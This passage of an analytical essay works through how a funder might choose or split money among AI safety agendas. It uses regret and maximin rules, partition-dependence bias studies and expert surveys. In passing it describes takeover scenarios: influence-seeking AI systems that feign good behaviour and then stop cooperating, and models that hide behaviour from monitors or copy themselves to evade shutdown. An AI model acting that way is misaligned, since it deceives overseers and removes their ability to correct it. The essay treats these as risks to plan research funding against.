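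With only one scenario, maximin, minimax regret and equal weights always agree, because each picks whatever is best in that scenario. But the choice of pathway now matters even more. NESO has reason to accept this because ministers choose the pathway and government policy can help bring it about, whereas a funder can't choose which AI threat will turn out to be real.

Capacity planners still use least worst regret. The British energy department's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (DESNZ, 2026) describes a recommendation to buy 5.0 GW in the final auction for 2027–28, including 0.4 GW on top of the least-worst-regret result. NESO now handles more of the uncertainty with statistical simulations, which leaves fewer scenarios on the list. With this shorter list, the rule no longer gave the usual level of caution, so NESO added the 0.4 GW to keep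 supplies about as reliable as in earlier years. The panel supports the addition but calls it ad hoc, and wants clearer rules for such additions as NESO moves towards a fully statistical method.

### What carries over to AI safety

Deleting one column at a time works as well for AI threats as for winters. The threats that determine the ranking may not be the ones the board has discussed most.

Other parts of the British experience don't apply to the funder. Energy planners have cost models, a price for lost electricity and records of past winters. The funder has nothing comparable on which to base its payoffs. The capacity scenarios can also be roughly ordered by how much capacity they require, which makes the extremes easy to find and a middling choice fairly safe. AI threats have no such order. Cooperative AI does best against conflict and worst against misuse, and neither threat is a stronger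 version of the other.

Energy planners can also correct their mistakes. NESO recommends one purchase about four years before a winter and another about one year before, and it can check its forecasts against what happens each winter. A funder can make new grants as research succeeds or fails, but it can't use a series of catastrophes to learn which threats should have had a column.

In both fields, the people who write the list may have a stake in the result. The panel points out that NESO has a reason to be too cautious, because a blackout would damage its reputation while it pays nothing for unnecessary power stations. The panel found no evidence that NESO had substantially exploited its position. A funder's advisers may work on one of the four agendas, so the board should have someone without that interest check which threats the advisers included.

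## Using estimated probabilities instead of equal weights

The equal-weight rule sets the probability of a fast takeover by counting the entries on the list of threats. The funder could instead estimate the probability that fast takeover is the real threat, assuming that some catastrophe threatens. The overall chance of an AI catastrophe, which people argue about more often, doesn't affect the ranking, because doubling it would double every agenda's expected payoff.

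### The break-even probability

Let t be the probability of fast takeover, and suppose for now that the other three threats share the rest equally. Control gets 40 against a fast takeover and averages 8 against the others, so its expected payoff is

40t + 8(1 − t) = 8 + 32t

The same calculation for the other agendas gives:

| | Expected payoff | t = 10% | t = 25% | t = 33.3% | t = 40% | t = 50% |
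|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 8 + 32t | 11.2 | 16 | **18.7** | **20.8** | **24** |
| Interpretability | 10 + 20t | 12 | 15 | 16.7 | 18 | 20 |
| Governance | 22 − 10t | **21** | **19.5** | **18.7** | 18 | 17 |
| Cooperative AI | 20 − 11t | 18.9 | 17.25 | 16.3 | 15.6 | 14.5 |

Control and governance tie when 8 + 32t = 22 − 10t, which gives t = 1/3. Control leads when t is higher, and governance leads when it is lower. The winner changes because the equal-weight values of t, 1/2 and 1/4, lie on opposite sides of 1/3.

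A funder who uses a single estimate of t avoids the reversal, because merging threats leaves the scores unchanged as long as the merged threat is given the sum of their probabilities. The estimate doesn't have to be very precise. The gap between the scores for control and governance is 42 times the difference between t and one third, so a funder who backs control when t is actually 30 per cent loses only 1.4 points.

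Interpretability never has the highest expected payoff in this table, and it wouldn't with any other probabilities, even if the last three threats weren't equally likely. A weighted average of the other agendas' payoffs, with eight parts control, three parts governance and one part cooperative AI, is 30.4, 10.3, 9 and 18.2 against the four threats. Interpretability's payoffs are 30, 10, 8 and 12, which are lower against every threat. So whatever the probabilities, at least one of the other three agendas must have a higher expected payoff. A funder willing to use any probabilities would therefore not pick interpretability as the single best agenda, even though it won under minimax regret with two threats and under maximin with four.

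### The pull towards equal shares

The probability people give a merged threat doesn't always equal the sum of the probabilities they give its parts. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five studies in which people's estimates leaned towards an equal share for each event on the list. Fox and Clemen suspect that people typically start by giving every event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Other explanations, such as that naming an event brings it to mind or that people are unsure what a vague category includes, could not fully account for the results.

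The wording of a question can pull probability estimates toward equal shares even without a list. In experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003, some people estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. Others estimated the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The event is the same, but the equal share is 50 per cent with the first wording and 14 per cent with the second.

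Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans. Their results can be turned into a rough measure of how strong the pull is, using a model from *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. It treats a stated probability as a mixture of what the person believes and an equal share for each of n events:

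stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × 1/n

Here w is the weight of the pull, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (the person ignores their own beliefs). If w is the same for both wordings, it equals the difference between the average answers divided by the difference between the equal shares.

| Question | Equal share, by wording | Average answer, by wording | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day of the week | 50% or 14% | 31.9% or 26.7% | 0.15 |
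| A sports result | 50% or 14% | 27.7% or 25.1% | 0.08 |
| A company in the Dow Jones index | 50% or 3% | 19.8% or 18.0% | 0.04 |
| Weather, with five days out of seven counting | 50% or 71% | 56.8% or 66.9% | 0.47 |
| Whether a job applicant gets an offer | 50% or 10% | 59.9% or 47.5% | 0.31 |

All five differences were in the expected direction, but the one for the company question was small enough to be due to chance, and the one for the sports question passed one statistical test and failed another. Most of the effects were also smaller than in 2003. A further experiment tested whether wording affects which bet people choose. In 2003, 23 per cent took the riskier of two bets when its wording suggested two possibilities, compared with 11 per cent when it suggested many. Ding and Feldman found 21 and 24 per cent, which is no evidence of an effect.

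They call their replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records it as mixed, and either label is fair. The failed betting experiment offers the funder only limited reassurance, because the funder puts stated probabilities into a formula, and any bias in them carries over into the ranking.

Suppose a board member believes that t is one half. On the two-threat list the equal share is also one half, so the pull changes nothing and control wins. On the four-threat list the pull is towards one quarter, and the member's stated probability is

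(1 − w) × 1/2 + w × 1/4 = 1/2 − w/4

This falls below one third if w is above two thirds. Governance then wins, although the member believes exactly what they did before.

A weight of two thirds is higher than any in the replication, but a much smaller weight is enough for a member whose belief is closer to the break-even point. For someone who thinks a fast takeover has a probability below one third, the problem is the two-threat list, which pulls the estimate up towards a half.

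| Believed probability of fast takeover | Weight above which the two lists give different winners |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 |
| 20% | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.17 |
| 35% | 0.17 |
| 40% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.76 |

With the job question's weight of 0.31, the reversal returns for anyone whose belief lies between about 26 and 37 per cent.

The pull could well be stronger for AI threats. The replication only hinted at a number of possibilities, whereas the funder's list spells them out. Most people also know more about the weather than about AI catastrophes. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* models people as estimating a probability by recalling cases and combining them with a starting assumption that all the listed events are equally likely. The less they know, the fewer cases they can recall and the more the starting assumption affects their estimate. Nobody can remember an AI takeover,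 so the assumption could greatly affect estimates of AI threats.

### Correcting for the list

A board can check itself for this bias by giving the two-threat list to half its members and the four-threat list to the other half. If both halves hold similar beliefs, their average answers for fast takeover should match without the bias. Suppose the averages are instead 44 and 34 per cent. In the model, the gap between them is w/4, so w is 0.4. The pull then adds 0.4 × 50 = 20 points to the first group's answer. The other 24 points are 60 per cent of the group's actual belief, which is therefore 40 per cent. With only ten members, though, a ten-point gap could easily be chance.

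Subtraction can also remove the pull towards equal shares from one person's answers. Suppose a member believes that fast takeover has a probability of one half and the other three threats one sixth each, and that w is again 0.4. If every question is a yes-or-no question, the equal share is always one half, so the pull adds the same 20 points to every answer. The member says 60 per cent for "fast takeover or conflict" and 30 per cent for "conflict". Subtracting the second answer from the first cancels the 20 points and leaves 30 for fast takeover. Similar subtractions leave 10 for each of the other threats. The four results add up to 60, and dividing each by 60 gives the member's original beliefs, one half for fast takeover and one sixth for each of the others.

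*Interior Additivity* reports preliminary evidence that a correction derived from its model reduces the bias. The paper covers quantities that vary continuously, so a board that applied the correction to AI threats would be experimenting, but it would at least learn whether its members' answers depend on how the threats are listed.

### What researchers said in 2020

Outside estimates could also help, but few people have asked experts to divide the probability among different AI catastrophes. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did so in August 2020, in the survey of 75 researchers whose largest category was "other scenarios". The five named scenarios were:

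- a single AI system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world;
- many AI systems that seek influence and eventually take over;
- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people want, so that people permanently lose some of their influence;
- a war made worse by AI;
- deliberate misuse.

The average answer was between 15 and 18 per cent for each of the five named scenarios and 25 per cent for "other scenarios". An equal split across the six entries would give each 16.7 per cent, so the averages look very much like the result of the pull towards equal shares that Fox and Clemen describe.

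The averages don't prove bias, because the individual answers were far from equal. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, and 64 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to at least three scenarios. If the researchers had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different entry, every average would have been one sixth without any bias. The actual disagreement was milder, as answers differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the scenario, compared with about 28 for six such camps. Some mixture of disagreement and bias could produce these results, and separating the two would require giving a different list to a similar group.

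The respondents also reported low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). Since starting work in the field, 69 per cent had lowered their estimate for the single dominant system. The survey also predates all of today's leading models.

### One scenario, three possible columns

Even with reliable estimates, the funder would have to decide where each scenario belongs in the table. Suppose the funder leaves out "other scenarios" and gives each of the five named ones a probability of one fifth. Four are fairly easy to place. The single dominant system counts as a fast takeover, the loss of influence to easily measured goals counts as gradual disempowerment, the war counts as multipolar conflict, and misuse already has its own category.

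The probability of a takeover by many AI systems is harder to estimate. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes this scenario. Influence-seeking AI systems spend years making themselves useful, because good behaviour is the best way to gain influence. Eventually society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once. Then there is a crisis, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, and the systems stop cooperating.

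One analyst could call this a fast takeover because the final breakdown is rapid. Another could call it gradual disempowerment because people had lost the ability to recover before the breakdown began. A third could call it multipolar conflict because there are many powerful systems. Christiano thinks the events might be hard to distinguish from a conflict, since many humans would probably sympathise with the AI systems. The takeover might also be bloodless, with generals one day finding that nobody carries out their orders.

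The funder's filing rule depends on when people lost their last realistic chance to recover, and the essay leaves room for different answers. Sienicki and Sienicki also stress that routes to catastrophe can interact, and they decline to put numerical probabilities on them. These are the expected payoffs with each choice:

| Takeover by many AI systems filed under | Control | Interpretability | Governance | Cooperative AI |
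|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeover | **20.8** | 18.0 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| Multipolar conflict | 14.0 | 13.6 | 16.4 | **23.4** |
| Gradual disempowerment | 13.4 | 14.0 | **21.6** | 15.8 |

In each row, the chosen threat has a probability of 40 per cent and the other three have 20 per cent each. Three analysts could agree on every scenario's probability and all sixteen payoffs and still recommend three different agendas. Two of the winners lead clearly, by more than five points. A board should therefore agree on which threat each hard-to-classify scenario belongs to before collecting probabilities.

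### Newer estimates

More recent work hasn't replaced the 2020 survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates the overall risk from four component probabilities and says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has asked experts for them. The Delphi panel run by Saeri and colleagues was similarly divided about its top concerns, but naming a concern doesn't give the probability that it is the real threat.

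The newest figures by cause come from AI models. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the same question in November. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 10 per cent. Kauk also asked each model to choose the most likely primary cause from four options. Loss of control over AI received 88 per cent of the answers, competitive pressure 10 per cent, organisational failures about 1 per cent, and malicious use almost none.

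It would be a mistake for the funder to use 88 per cent as t, which would put control ahead of governance by 36.2 to 13.2. The 88 per cent is the share of answers that put loss of control first, not the probability of it. If every answer gave loss of control a 40 per cent chance and the other causes 20 per cent each, the share would be 100 per cent. Kauk's categories also differ from the funder's, since loss of control can be slow, and "competitive pressure" includes both automated warfare and growing dependence on AI.

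These 241 opinions are not independent either. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, shaped by how developers trained them, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. AI researchers disagree much more than the models do. When 1,321 researchers answered the same question about overall risk, the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, compared with 3.5 to 15.8 per cent for the models. A board that asked a single AI model for probabilities would not see this disagreement.

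### Working with a range

With evidence this thin, the funder should use a range of probabilities for each threat, which is easier to defend than a single value. The funder can recalculate the expected payoffs across that range and report which agenda ranks first in each part of it, much as Palmer and colleagues recommended for Britain's electricity network.

Suppose the board's estimates run from 10 to 50 per cent for fast takeover and from 10 to 40 per cent for multipolar conflict, with the remainder divided equally between gradual disempowerment and misuse. This table shows the leading agenda and its lead in points over the runner-up:

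| | Conflict 10% | Conflict 20% | Conflict 30% | Conflict 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeover 10% | Governance, 13.8 | Governance, 9.0 | Governance, 2.1 | Cooperative AI, 4.8 |
| Fast takeover 20% | Governance, 9.6 | Governance, 6.8 | Cooperative AI, 0.1 | Cooperative AI, 7.0 |
| Fast takeover 30% | Governance, 4.6 | Governance, 2.2 | Cooperative AI, 2.1 | Cooperative AI, 6.6 |
| Fast takeover 40% | Control, 0.4 | Control, 2.8 | Control, 0.7 | Cooperative AI, 3.8 |
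| Fast takeover 50% | Control, 4.0 | Control, 4.0 | Control, 3.5 | Cooperative AI, 1.0 |

The break-even value of one third for fast takeover no longer determines the ranking by itself, because cooperative AI ranks first if conflict is likely enough. The size of the top agenda's lead shows how much a disagreement about probabilities matters. Two members who both put fast takeover at 20 per cent, but put conflict at 20 and 30 per cent, would back different agendas. But the second member would favour cooperative AI by only 0.1 points, far less than the uncertainty in the payoffs, and so could accept governance and lose almost nothing.

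Dividing the remainder equally also hides that a different division can change the ranking. With fast takeover at 40 per cent and conflict at 10, control wins by 24.1 to 21.2 if the other 50 per cent is all misuse, but governance wins by 20.2 to 18.1 if it is all gradual disempowerment. A board whose estimates fall near this part of the table should vary that division too.

The table also shows which evidence is worth gathering. If everyone puts fast takeover at 50 per cent and conflict between 10 and 30 per cent, a better estimate of conflict can't change which agenda ranks first. It can if they put fast takeover at 20 per cent, and the board could then study how rival states have handled past incidents involving military AI and whether they kept disputes from spreading.

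To narrow the range for fast takeover, the board would need to know how much warning people would get. Realistic trials could measure how often monitors catch a model that is hiding its behaviour, and how long operators take to shut down one that has copied itself elsewhere. Fast takeover differs from gradual disempowerment in whether people could still take back control just before the end. A bank or ministry could test a small part of that now by switching off its AI systems for a week and seeing whether staff can still do the work.

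## Splitting the budget instead of picking one agenda

So far the funder has had to give the whole budget to one agenda. Many funders can divide their budgets, and two of the three rules favour doing so. Suppose at first that payoffs are proportional to the share of the budget, so an agenda with 30 per cent of the money achieves 30 per cent of each of its payoffs.

Under equal weights, splitting the budget can't beat giving it all to the best agenda, because the average payoff of a mix is an average of the agendas' own average payoffs. Control still gets the whole budget when the list has two threats, and governance gets it when the list has four.

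Maximin and minimax regret favour mixes because the agendas have different weak points. Control does little against "everything else" and governance does little against a fast takeover, so a funder who splits the budget between them avoids spending all of it poorly against any one threat. Under maximin, mixing helps only if the options do worst in different situations. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* gives an example of two medical treatments that could both turn out as badly as the evidence allows at the same time. Under maximin, every patient then gets the treatment with the better worst case. Under minimax regret, the patients are still divided between the treatments, because either might prove better.

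### Finding the best mix

Take maximin with two threats. Let c be control's share, and give the rest to governance. The payoffs of the mix are

fast takeover: 40c + 12(1 − c) = 12 + 28c

everything else: 8c + 22(1 − c) = 22 − 14c

As c grows, the first payoff rises and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal. They are equal when 42c = 10, which gives control 24 per cent of the budget and governance 76 per cent. Both payoffs are then 18.7, whereas governance alone guarantees 12.

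Adding interpretability or cooperative AI can't improve on this. When the probability of a fast takeover is one third, the break-even point, control and governance both have an expected payoff of 18.7, and the other two agendas have less. No mix of the four can therefore have an expected payoff above 18.7. Since a mix's worst payoff can't be higher than its expected payoff, its worst payoff can't be above 18.7 either.

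This is Wald's game against Nature again, and one third is the probability a hostile Nature would choose. The same method works for regret. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) explains that if Nature tries to maximize regret, the planner's equilibrium strategy is a minimax-regret choice.

With two agendas and two threats, minimax regret gives each agenda a share of the budget proportional to its largest lead over the other. Control's lead of 28 points against a fast takeover is twice governance's lead of 14 against everything else, so control gets two thirds of the money. A formula in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* gives the largest regret under this split as 28 × 14 / (28 + 14) = 9.3 points.

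These are the best mixes under both rules:

| | Control | Interpretability | Governance | Cooperative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin, two threats | 24% | 0% | 76% | 0% |
| Maximin, four threats | 23% | 0% | 47% | 30% |
| Minimax regret, two threats | 67% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Minimax regret, four threats | 31% | 0% | 17% | 51% |

Substituting the shares into the payoff table confirms the scores to within about 0.3 points, a difference due to rounding. With the four-threat maximin mix, for example, the payoff against conflict is 0.23 × 6 + 0.47 × 4 + 0.30 × 48 = 17.7. Readers can check that no other mix does better under maximin by using probabilities of 38 per cent for fast takeover, 41 for gradual disempowerment and 21 for conflict. For minimax regret, the probabilities for the same check are 24 per cent for fast takeover, 32 for conflict and 44 for misuse.

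### What mixing does to the reversals

Splitting the budget makes the reversals smaller. A longer list of threats moved the whole budget when the funder could choose only one agenda, but it moves 30 per cent under maximin and 51 per cent under minimax regret when the funder can split the money. In both cases, all the money that moves goes to cooperative AI, which received nothing under the shorter list.

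A funder who splits the budget using the two-threat list is still poorly protected against conflict. The two-threat maximin mix guarantees 18.7 points against the listed threats, but it achieves only 4.5 if conflict is the real threat. The two-threat regret mix limits regret to 9.3 on the listed threats, but its regret against conflict is 42.7, slightly worse than funding control alone. Planning for four threats when only those two matter can lose far fewer points. Judged by the two-threat list, the four-threat maximin mix still guarantees 17.7, one point less than the best possible.

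Interpretability won twice as a compromise when the funder could choose only one agenda, but it gets no money in any of these mixes. A funder who can split the budget does better against every threat by dividing interpretability's money among three specialist agendas (control, governance and cooperative AI) in the ratio 8:3:1.

Not every threat affects the final mix. The four-threat maximin mix has a payoff of 19.0 against misuse, which is above its worst payoff, so deleting misuse would leave the shares unchanged. Under minimax regret, the funder could instead delete gradual disempowerment without changing the shares. By Anderson and Zachary's result, at most four threats can determine the mix, because dividing a budget among four agendas means choosing three shares and giving the fourth agenda whatever remains.

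A funder who distrusts all this arithmetic might give each agenda a quarter:

| | Even split | Best mix | Best single agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst payoff, two threats | 15 | 18.7 | 12 |
| Worst payoff, four threats | 13.25 | 17.7 | 8 |
| Largest regret, two threats | 17.25 | 9.3 | 12 |
| Largest regret, four threats | 31.5 | 20.8 | 31 |

The even split is a decent choice for a cautious funder, since its worst payoff is better than that of any single agenda on both lists. It is a poor choice for a funder who wants to limit regret. On the four-threat list, it does slightly worse on regret than giving everything to cooperative AI, because it scores only 16.5 of a possible 48 points against conflict.

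### Diminishing returns

An agenda's payoff probably doesn't grow in proportion to its budget, because the first grants in a field pay for the best people and projects and later grants pay for weaker ones. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI company should divide its computing power among making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. In the model's main version, halving the share for capability research slows that research to 71 per cent of its former pace, because the pace is proportional to the square root of the share.

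If the funder's payoffs follow the same pattern, a quarter of the budget achieves half of an agenda's full payoff. Every agenda then gets some money under every rule, because the first pound given to a neglected agenda is worth so much. Here are the best shares with two threats and then with four:

| | Equal weights | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 39% → 22% | 6% → 4% | 35% → 22% |
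| Interpretability | 27% → 19% | 10% → 12% | 26% → 16% |
| Governance | 20% → 33% | 46% → 57% | 23% → 19% |
| Cooperative AI | 14% → 26% | 38% → 27% | 17% → 42% |

The reversals are milder again. Switching to the longer list now moves about a quarter of the budget under equal weights and minimax regret, and about an eighth under maximin. Governance gets the largest grant on both lists under maximin, but the largest grant still moves from control to governance under equal weights, and from control to cooperative AI under minimax regret.

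Interpretability gets a share again because, with diminishing returns, moving its money to the other three agendas would add to grants that are already large. The square root is only one possible pattern of returns, and nobody has measured the actual pattern for any of these agendas. If returns are closer to proportional, the best shares are closer to those in the earlier table.

### Minimum grants

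Small grants can also be useless, for instance if they can't pay for a laboratory or keep a team together. If a grant achieves nothing unless it is at least a quarter of the budget, and payoffs are otherwise proportional again, the threshold hardly matters. Under minimax regret with four threats, the funder would raise governance's share from 17 to 25 per cent, and the largest regret would grow from 20.8 to 22.1.

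A minimum of 40 per cent is much more damaging, because the funder can then afford only two agendas. With two threats, the best maximin split is 40 per cent for interpretability and 60 per cent for governance, which guarantees 17.2 points. With four threats, interpretability gets nothing, and the best split is 60 per cent for governance and 40 per cent for cooperative AI, which guarantees only 10.8. A larger minimum grant brings the funder closer to having to choose a single agenda.

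### Agendas that affect one another

The calculations so far treat the agendas' payoffs as independent, but one agenda may make another more useful. For example, researchers who can read a model's internal states might build better monitors. Suppose the payoff against a fast takeover rises by ten points when control and interpretability each get at least a tenth of the budget. Maximin then gives each of them exactly a tenth. With two threats, governance gets the other 80 per cent. With four, governance gets 48 per cent and cooperative AI gets 32 per cent. The guaranteed payoff rises by about a point on each list, to 19.4 with two threats and 18.7 with four, but splitting the threats still raises cooperative AI's share from nothing to almost a third of the budget.

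Agendas can also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail in the same conditions, they fail together one time in ten, and the last nine add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. For example, developers may be unwilling to make the sacrifices that safety requires. That could undermine both control and interpretability, and funding both would then achieve less than their payoffs suggest. They recommend that researchers often give priority to techniques with unusual weaknesses, even over more reliable ones.

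Effects like these can matter more than the payoffs themselves. Gan used minimax regret to choose fixed shares of computing power that would suit 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In one main case, these shares left the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would have. Learning whether safety research also speeds up capability research would have removed this regret, while learning whether safety research was unusually unproductive would not have reduced it at all. These figures assume a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. Still, a funder with money for one more study might do better to investigate how the agendas affect one another than to refine all sixteen payoffs.

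### Even splits and the list of categories

A board may divide the money in a way that feels fair without calculating a mix. Psychologists have found that such divisions depend heavily on the categories people see.

In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) asked graduate students to divide a university's financial aid among six income brackets. Some students saw five brackets for incomes up to $75,000 and one above, while others saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above. The first group gave 95.9 per cent of the aid to families below that line, and the second gave 47.7 per cent, although the instructions described the brackets as arbitrary.

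Another of their experiments, on hypothetical gifts to charity, is closer to the funder's problem. People gave an international fund 21 per cent on average when they saw it and four local funds as five separate options, and 55 per cent when the four local funds appeared under a single "local" heading.

The finding about financial aid has held up well. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated the experiment with 121 people at an American college where financial aid had been a subject of protest, and got 94.7 and 49.4 per cent. They then showed another 98 people both sets of brackets side by side, and assigned each person one set to use based on the last digit of their student number. The figures were still 93.0 and 51.7 per cent.

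Other results are weaker. *Diversification bias and partition dependence* (Li, 2022) found both effects among 607 Americans online, but they were smaller, and the charity effect was only about a third of its original size. A reviewer quoted in Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022) suspected that many people would misunderstand the charity task, which asked some participants to divide 100 per cent twice. Zax, Bass and colleagues found no clear effect when 300 people chose sweets from differently arranged bowls.

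Expertise may not reduce the effect much. Fox and colleagues found a weaker effect among people with more relevant experience, but Li did not. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011) found in *Corporate Capital Allocation* that companies lean towards investing equally in their business units, however many they have. Experienced managers did much the same with an imaginary company, and their allocations changed with how it was divided.

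Spreading money can also be costly. In *Warm Glow, Information, and Inefficient Charitable Giving*, Null had more than 200 real donors divide a gift among charities. Most gave to several development charities with similar missions and lost some matching money by doing so, because gifts to some charities were matched at a higher rate than gifts to others.

The funder's even split has the same weakness. It gives control 25 per cent of the budget, but if someone lists monitoring and access restrictions as separate agendas, control gets 40 per cent. A board could instead give each threat an equal share and spend it on the best agenda against that threat. With two threats, control and governance would get half each. With four, governance would get half, and control and cooperative AI a quarter each. Xing and colleagues' second experiment suggests that showing the board both lists would not be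 enough to remove the effect. A safer procedure is to agree on the payoffs first, calculate the best mix for each list, and then discuss what would be fair.
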